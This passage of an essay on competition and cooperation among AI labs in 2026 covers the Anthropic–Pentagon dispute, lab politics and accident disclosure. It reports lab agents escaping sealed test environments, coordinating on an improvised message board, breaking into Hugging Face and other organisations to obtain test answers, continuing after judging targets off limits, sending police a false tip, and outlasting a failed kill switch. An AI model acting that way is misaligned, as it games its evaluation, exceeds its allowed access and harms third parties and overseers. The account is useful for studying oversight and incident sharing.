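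In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026) explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and he feared that AI could combine them into a full picture of anybody's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thinks today's models are too unreliable to choose targets, though he thinks such weapons may one day be critical for national defence.

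Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the Pentagon had no interest in either use but wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This position is partly reasonable, because an army can't easily plan around a supplier's list of exceptions, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide what the military may do. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said it was free to choose another supplier.

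On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused, pointing out that the two threats implied Claude was both dangerous and essential.

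On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred companies that do business with the military from dealing with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped Amazon, Google and Microsoft from renting computing power to Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Anthropic gave evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

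A large customer can break a shared limit even without such a penalty. Suppose three labs each sell $100 million of services a year to a defence ministry, and all three forbid a certain use. The ministry offers to split the whole $300 million among the labs that allow it. If only one accepts, it gains $200 million and the others each lose their $100 million, so each has a strong reason to accept before the others do. If all three accept, each earns $100 million as before, but none of them still forbids the use.

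### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the same day the government punished Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims the same two limits as Anthropic and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger wording on surveillance on 2 March.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract after 2 March |
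|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where the law allows it | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | The model may not direct them on its own where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| How the company can check | It can't; it doesn't see how the Pentagon uses Claude | It runs the model in the cloud with its own filters and has cleared staff involved |

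The two companies ended up fairly close on surveillance, since the new wording covers the purchased data that worried Amodei. They differ more on weapons. OpenAI's wording prohibits only what law or policy already restricts, though the company also argues that a model available only through the cloud couldn't power a fully autonomous weapon. OpenAI's arrangement is easier to enforce than Anthropic's, at least if the Pentagon lets OpenAI's staff see enough.

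Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI published only extracts of the contract. The Intercept (2026) complained that the company offered no proof. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, written while details were still emerging, called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best".

Although OpenAI and Anthropic both opposed labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, they came away trusting each other less. OpenAI tried to help its competitor by telling the government that Anthropic should not get this label and asking the Pentagon to offer every lab the terms OpenAI had received. But in a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of its messaging "straight up lies".

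### Support from rivals' employees

Employees at rival companies supported Anthropic more openly than their employers did. In the letter *We Will Not Be Divided*, Google and OpenAI employees asked their companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" against the Pentagon's demands, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. A second coalition included unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

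More than 100 Google workers also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for similar limits on Gemini (Fortune (2026)). Less than two weeks later, Dean joined more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees in filing a court brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan (2026), *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They signed in a personal capacity. Four technology trade associations also filed a brief on Anthropic's side.

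If the companies had agreed to refuse together, as the letter asked, they might have broken competition law. In 1983 about a hundred Washington lawyers stopped accepting court appointments to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott, even though the lawyers also said they were defending their clients' rights. AI labs would have had a better argument, because they would have been refusing certain uses rather than demanding more money. But a lab that wanted to avoid the legal risk would have had to refuse on its own.

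### Two courts, two answers

The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
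| Result | Anthropic won, and the judge permanently blocked the wider ban | The government won, 2–1 |

The California judge relied partly on the government's behaviour. The Pentagon official Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat, then two days later, on 4 March, emailed Amodei about a new contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

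The appeals court applied a broader 2018 law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require hostile intent and accepted the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation. The majority cited an agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions. The California court had given that episode little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law required malice too.

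According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if Anthropic can't change the model after delivery. This reasoning could affect every lab, because all of them train models to refuse some requests. A lab that trains its model to refuse more than its rivals may now be easier to exclude. The ruling gives companies that sell to the Pentagon a reason to weaken a safety practice they share.

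Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018.

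For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts but can't enforce the wider ban. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors relying on Claude still face legal risk. In September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

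Other officials have been keener to work with the company. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model. By early December Anthropic had made Mythos 5.2 available to approved cybersecurity teams across the American public sector through Amazon's government cloud. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months. Nobody has published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. Anthropic's bargaining position seems to depend on how much the government needs a particular model.

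### Whether the labs ever shared a limit

The leading AI companies probably had no shared limit on military use even before the dispute. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Amodei's concerns. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google had withdrawn its pledge against weapons and certain kinds of surveillance in February 2025. xAI had agreed to supply models for classified work. When Google made its own classified deal in April 2026, for "any lawful government purpose", it said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium of leading AI labs" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026)).

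Anthropic kept its limits after its competitors had accepted the Pentagon's clause, so it was following its own rule rather than a shared norm. OpenAI is harder to classify because it claimed that several other labs generally shared its red lines, negotiated for some limits, and published them again in July. The employees' letters may be the best evidence of a common standard, but only among staff, who don't sign the contracts.

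In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone video under Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work in 2018, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2026 close to 600 employees signed a letter against the classified Gemini deal, but the company went ahead anyway (Fortune, 2026). The signatories made up nearly one in twenty of Alphabet's employees in 2018 and about one in three hundred in 2026. Google's dismissal of about 50 people in 2024, after protests against a contract with Israel, may have discouraged others from signing.

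Google's departure from Maven did not stop the project, because the Pentagon found other contractors, including Palantir. A company's refusal changes what the customer can do only if its competitors also refuse or can't do the work. Google still seems to have some limits of its own, since in February it dropped out of a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review (The Next Web). But once a general-purpose model is running on a classified network, Google can't easily tell whether somebody is using it for similar work.

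### A border through the research community

Chinese and American researchers still attend many of the same conferences, but they write fewer of their papers together. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that joint AI research between the two countries peaked in 2019. The Wire China reports her findings and lists several likely causes, including visa restrictions, US limits on joint research, and the China Initiative, an American campaign against economic espionage that ended up mostly targeting academics of Chinese heritage.

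The decline is not because China does less research. At NeurIPS 2025, one of the most important machine learning conferences, China presented more papers than the United States, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor.

On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook with a rule against reviewing papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a broad government database that includes Huawei, SenseTime and dozens of other Chinese organisations. Chinese professional bodies called for a boycott and withdrew travel funding. Four days later the organisers apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. They had meant to link to a narrower list of people such as drug traffickers and terrorists.

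Even after the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when assessing scientists, and it began discussing how Chinese conferences could compete. Some researchers decided not to submit papers because they feared that doing so would look politically incorrect and hurt their careers. A computer scientist at an American public university described similar caution on the American side, saying that everyone "tends to overreact" to be safe.

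Similarly, in 2019 the engineering association IEEE stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers, then reversed the decision within days. In both cases, an organisation did more than the law required because breaking sanctions can be very expensive, while excluding a few reviewers has few immediate consequences. Governments can therefore divide researchers unintentionally by making rules that are hard to understand.

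Export controls deliberately divide American and Chinese companies. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the details several times. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The controls may help American labs slow down, because a longer lead gives them more time to spend on safety. But Chinese labs have less reason to agree to a common pace if they believe the United States wants to keep them behind permanently. They may also rely more on distillation to catch up.

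On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The governments hadn't agreed on any limits, but a channel for incidents could be useful without them. In November, Caroline Zier, who leads national security strategy at OpenAI, said negotiators should be "very aware" of what they can expect in return for the information they share, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

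### Whether to include Chinese groups

There is a good security argument for keeping Chinese companies out of an alliance like the Frontier Model Forum. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report security flaws in their products to the government within two days. If a Chinese member learned from Google how to get past a model's safeguards, and its own model had the same flaw, it might have to tell the government before Google had fixed Gemini. American labs also accuse several Chinese developers of copying their models, so they would be sharing warnings about attacks with some of the companies they suspect. Anthropic has gone further than most, giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue, according to Amodei, to stop companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude.

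Excluding Chinese developers also has drawbacks. Most of the leading ones publish their models' weights, so a dangerous ability in one of those models could reach anyone in the world, and a warning shared only among American companies would do little to prevent that. An agreement to slow down would have the same weakness if it covered only American companies. Zhipu, one of the few Chinese developers that signed the Seoul safety commitments, has been on a US export blacklist since January 2025, which does not encourage others to sign.

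In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software that much of the internet relied on. The engineer reported it to the volunteers who maintained the software, which helped them protect users everywhere. The Chinese government then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the authorities. Engineers at a Chinese company were willing to warn foreigners about a serious danger, but their government gave them a reason to handle the next one differently.

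Whether American and Chinese groups should share safety information probably depends on what the information is. Methods for testing whether a model deceives its users, or for shutting down a runaway agent, make everyone safer and reveal little about how to build a stronger model. Researchers from American labs already discuss such subjects with Chinese colleagues. At a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI joined academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences to set priorities for safety research. Details of unfixed flaws or signs of an attack in progress are much riskier to share, and an alliance could keep them within a smaller group.

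### Rules that suit some groups better

California's SB 1047 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI divided the American groups in different ways.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Signed, with reservations |
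| Meta | Opposed | Refused |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Signed only the safety and security chapter |

SB 1047 would have applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI safety instead and that the bill would drive talent out of California. Meta, which published its models' weights, feared liability for what strangers did with them.

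Anthropic first asked for a bill that punished harm after it happened instead of dictating precautions, and legislators made some of the changes it wanted. Musk's support for the bill surprised many people, since it would have covered xAI too. He had warned about AI for years, but xAI was also behind at the time, and a rule that burdened the leaders might have helped it catch up. A company's position can be both sincere and profitable, so it is weak evidence of how much the company cares about safety.

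The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. Its safety chapter covers risk assessment, security and incident reporting for the most capable models. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law, while xAI objected to the rules on copyright. But five of the six leading American groups, including Microsoft, accepted the same safety chapter, probably because they would have had to meet similar duties without it.

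In Washington, the groups have disagreed mainly over whether federal law should replace state AI laws. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, while Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon reportedly lobbied for it. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Amodei's principles of November 2026 would still leave states room to go further than federal law.

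Anthropic's June 2026 framework uses the EU's threshold for identifying the riskiest models, 10^25 calculations. An American law based on the framework would therefore cover much the same models, and companies that already follow the EU code would have less to change than Meta. The threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047, so the framework could cover smaller models, although it exempts smaller companies.

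The export control bills that Amodei supports create a different division, between Anthropic and Nvidia. Nvidia wants to sell more chips in China, while Anthropic wants the government to restrict those sales further. The two companies disagree even though Nvidia owns shares in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing.

### Rival political funds

The groups and their leaders also pay for opposing campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants light national rules in place of separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity also support it. The fund said it raised $125 million in 2025.

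Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, both former members of Congress, lead the organisation, which hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million. Meta set up its own funds, with about $65 million for state elections.

| Fund | Main known donors | Sum |
|---|---|---|
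| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | $125 million raised in 2025 |
| Meta's funds | Meta | About $65 million, by February 2026 |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic, February 2026 |

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, as its first target. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of frontier models. Public First Action's allies supported him, so money from OpenAI's president and money from Anthropic were on opposite sides of the same election.

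Brockman donated to Leading the Future as an individual, and OpenAI is not known to have given to it. Still, his position looks awkward, because in November 2026 he and Altman called for common limits on how capable AI may become, about a year after he began funding a campaign against a legislator who had proposed much milder rules. He could reply that he wants national limits and objects only to separate state ones. That would be easier to believe if the fund also supported candidates who want strict national limits.

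These campaigns could make cooperation harder even if neither side wins. A safety team at OpenAI can work with Anthropic while their leaders disagree about a bill, but a chief executive will find it harder to propose a joint standard to someone whose money is helping to defeat his allies. Legislators may also start to see any safety proposal as a move by one company against another.

### Where the positions have moved closer

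OpenAI and Anthropic now agree on more than the spending suggests. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI told California's governor in October 2026 that it supported requiring "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which contained both requirements. OpenAI also supports federal testing of advanced models, perhaps through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic wants testing and audits too.

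A measure that the groups agree on may not work. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called technical kill switches redundant. A company that supports audits can also still face complaints about its own testing. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices in November, and the company called the suit unfair.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also moved closer on military uses. OpenAI now supports legislation on the riskiest ones, and Amodei argued in February, in part, that the law had not caught up with what AI can do. If Congress banned a particular use, a lab that refused to allow it would not lose a Pentagon contract to one that agreed.

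## Accidents and attacks: when they unite the groups and when they divide them

An accident can change what AI companies want within days, and it could either unite or divide them. People tend to blame a whole industry for one company's disaster, so a scare gives every company a reason to want the most careless one to improve. For this reason, Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece, calls the largest AI companies hostages of one another. But the company at fault may also hide what happened for fear of lawsuits, while its competitors advertise how much safer they are. Then nobody learns enough to prevent the next accident. The leading groups had enough accidents in 2026 to test both predictions.

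### Break-ins by the labs' own agents

In July, OpenAI tested how well some of its models could break into computer systems. The test environment was meant to be sealed off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got onto the internet, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran programs on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

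The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it didn't run them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

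Three other labs had similar incidents. Claude models broke into three organisations during tests between April and July, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists one break-in by Meta's Muse and three by Google's Gemini. The causes differed. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet by accident and that Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents broke through barriers, and some carried on after reasoning that Hugging Face was probably off limits.

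### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents at OpenAI exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One internal team |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to similar behaviour, and they let the test continue | The responders on call |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a software flaw that its agents had exploited | JFrog, which makes the software |
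| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility | Everyone, including rival labs |
| 24 July | Anthropic finds its three break-ins | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic sends out notices | Its contractor Irregular, and the two victims it could reach |
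| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings | Everyone |
| 5 August | Meta discloses its break-in | Everyone |
| 18 September | Google discloses its break-ins, which happened in May | Everyone |
| 23 September | Australia's prime minister reveals that an OpenAI agent got into a government health portal in June | Everyone |

There is no public sign that any lab privately warned another before these announcements. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*, OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later. The public statement therefore served as the warning, and it worked fairly well. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and published its own failures nine days after OpenAI's statement.

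If OpenAI had told its rivals in May that agents were escaping from test environments, Anthropic and Google might have found their first break-ins within weeks and prevented any later ones. But OpenAI's own leaders had not understood the warning, so the company could hardly have passed it on. The managers who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board another team had noticed in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

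OpenAI warned JFrog one day after opening a security incident. Security researchers have long told software makers about flaws before telling anyone else, but labs have no such custom for telling a rival that their agents have misbehaved. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers models that act autonomously, but no member has said publicly that it used the agreement in this case.

The testing company Irregular may have passed a warning from Anthropic to Meta. Irregular was Anthropic's partner in the tests that went wrong, and Meta blamed its own break-in on a misconfiguration during Irregular's testing. A shared contractor can repeat one mistake at several labs, but once one client reports the mistake, the contractor can check its work for the others. Meta's announcement came nine days after Anthropic notified Irregular, which fits this explanation, though Meta may have found the problem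 by itself. Anthropic was less inclined to blame the contractor and said it would fix the faults "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

Other disclosures took much longer. Google reported its May break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the June access to a Medicare statistics portal, about three months after it happened. OpenAI may not have noticed the access for part of that time. But it had been reviewing its agents' past behaviour since July, and a government has a strong claim to be told early when its health systems are involved.

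A lab that keeps quiet has a fair chance of escaping blame, because outsiders often can't tell whose agent they are dealing with. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In September the research lab Transluce described attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled the work of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute them. The quick disclosures in July therefore deserve more credit, although OpenAI had less choice than it might seem, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their records.

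### Similar pauses, decided separately

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after these incidents.

| Company | When | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 to 25 July | The hacking test, then all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
| Anthropic | From 23 July | All cybersecurity tests, and later some higher-risk training for several weeks |
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
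| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI | From late September | Training, testing and other work in which its most capable models use tools |

None of these pauses depended on what another company did. Anthropic's July decision comes closest to a shared response because it followed OpenAI's announcement, but Anthropic was checking its own tests and didn't ask OpenAI for anything in return. This is the second step on the ladder of cooperation, where companies act alike without an agreement.

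The pauses mostly affected research and testing. Anthropic kept releasing models through the autumn, including updates to Mythos and Fable, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pauses don't seem to have slowed the company for long. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

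The pauses didn't solve the problem either. In August OpenAI told its staff to stop any activity that set off a severe alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Fladgate reports that an automatic kill switch failed on 20 September and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

Outside investigators probably helped rival labs more than the pauses did. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Competitors could then read how training had encouraged the agents to cheat and to talk to one another, and check their own models for the same behaviour. OpenAI chose to allow this review, and a lab with more to hide could have refused.

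The scare also brought the companies closer, but mainly in what they discussed and planned. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was planning a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Fladgate adds that Musk proposed having rival labs test one another's models before release. The leading chief executives endorsed a slower pace that month.

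### What investigators do to candour

The FTC began looking into the labs in the summer and confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. The FTC wants documents about incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and plans to make senior executives testify. It is investigating possible harm to consumers, including whether the companies misled them. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate investigation of OpenAI in September.

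Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that developers should be liable when their hacking tests end in real hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Liability would give labs a good reason to seal their tests properly, but it would also make it riskier to warn a competitor frankly. Staying silent is also legally risky, because a company that hides an incident while advertising its safety may be deceiving its customers. A careful lawyer might therefore advise the company to report the incident to the authorities but tell its rivals as little as possible.

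A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would have removed only part of the legal risk of sharing warnings. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes the bill's antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data. A victim could still use a warning as evidence of negligence.

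A duty to report could help more, because labs would no longer be volunteering evidence against themselves. In October Anthropic's models tried to get into several government sites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The administration's Super Intelligence Force responded by telling the whole industry to report and fix incidents immediately. By passing the lessons on to every lab, officials could provide the early warning that the labs did not give one another in May.

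So far the labs have blamed one another surprisingly little, probably in part because four of them disclosed break-ins within about two months and few could claim a better record. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. Nobody is known to have died or lost a large sum of money in these incidents, and a worse accident at a single lab would test the companies' restraint much more.

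### Sharing a dangerous discovery

On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two encryption standards that the US government published in 2024 to withstand future quantum computers. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The finding could have been far more dangerous than a break-in. Banks and messaging services have begun to adopt such standards.

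The attack has no practical use at present because it is faster than older methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. In an invented example, the old attack on a key of size n takes 2^n steps and the new one takes 10^300 × 2^(n/2). At a size of 256, the old attack needs about 10^77 steps and the new one more than 10^338. The new attack is faster only when n is above about 2,000. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the number of quantum operations needed to break today's encryption with the real method has at least 302 digits.

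Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing, but no rival lab is among the known early readers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, then assessed the result. The panel resembles the committee that reviewed fission papers in 1940, but it can't delay publication. It agreed that current systems were safe but expected others to improve the attack soon. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel advised users to combine schemes based on different mathematics and urged labs to work with the wider field.

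Hints of the secret result came out before publication. On the Friday before, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming, though it would not endanger systems in use. That Sunday, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the panel's website. People guessed that AI had broken the world's encryption, and some experts complained to CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic, including in boardrooms. Anthropic's earlier cryptographic findings, published in July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, also affected no system in use.

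This was a fairly responsible way to share a finding, but it was an easy case because publishing did little harm and showed investors and customers how capable Anthropic's unreleased models were. If the attack had worked on real keys, other labs would have needed to know quickly, because their models might also find it and the labs might publish it or let users ask for it. But telling them would also have shown them where to look. No lab has announced a rule for that situation. On 3 December the White House and the Accord's signatories repeated the government's view that recent discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. That statement doesn't settle who should be told about future discoveries.

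### What the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Much the same had happened in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which was running at low power and escaped damage. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors wanted to warn other plants, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. At OpenAI in May 2026, too, some people had seen the danger but those who needed to know had not heard about it.

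Live Science reports that public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. By December 1979, the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO works. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch people work, and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the heads of the other companies, so a chief executive whose plant gets a bad grade has to face his peers. INPO also collects reports of mishaps and sends the lessons to every member.

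Nuclear companies have some financial reason to take the grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) seriously. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Under US federal law, every reactor operator may also have to pay roughly $160 million per reactor towards the damage from a serious accident at any plant, so one company's carelessness can cost all the others money.

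The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO's peer pressure with the power to shut a plant. In the 1980s INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked much better once the plant was losing money every day. INPO wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

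| | American nuclear operators | Leading AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection by competitors | Regular visits to every plant | A pilot test of released models in 2025, and talks about another arrangement |
| Shared lessons from accidents | A common system for all operators | The Forum's agreement, whose use in 2026 is not public |
| Shared financial risk | A mutual insurer and a common duty to pay | No common fund |
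| A regulator behind the inspectors | Can close a plant | No federal regulator that licenses frontier models |

The planned standards body would fill some of these gaps. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and it would write rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release, and accredit auditors. The three founders have not settled who can join or whether the body would test models itself. Meta's models would probably not be among the first it assesses. The body is reportedly patterned on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers, which can fine or expel its members, who must belong to it to deal with the public. A government agency oversees that organisation, but the AI body would start without one overseeing it.

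In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a legally binding deal to test each other's models, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*. Neither would keep the other's data. The deal would turn their 2025 pilot into something closer to peer review, but it would cover only models already on sale, and much of the worst behaviour in 2026 came from unreleased models inside the labs. An INPO team inspects a nuclear plant in person, and the equivalent here would be a rival's engineers inspecting OpenAI's test environments.

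Inspection by a rival's engineers is much harder for an AI lab to accept than it was for a nuclear power company. In 1979 most American power companies had a monopoly in their own region, so they lost no customers by showing a neighbour how they ran a reactor. OpenAI's research environment, by contrast, contains the secrets that Anthropic would most like to have. Independent inspectors could reduce this problem, though a rival's engineers would probably know better where to look.

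### An accident just before a rival's launch

Suppose lab A's agents accidentally shut down the computers of a large hospital group on Tuesday, and lab B plans to release a similar model on Friday. B could wait a month to check for the same fault and repair it, but it would lose $200 million in profit, mostly to a third lab, C.

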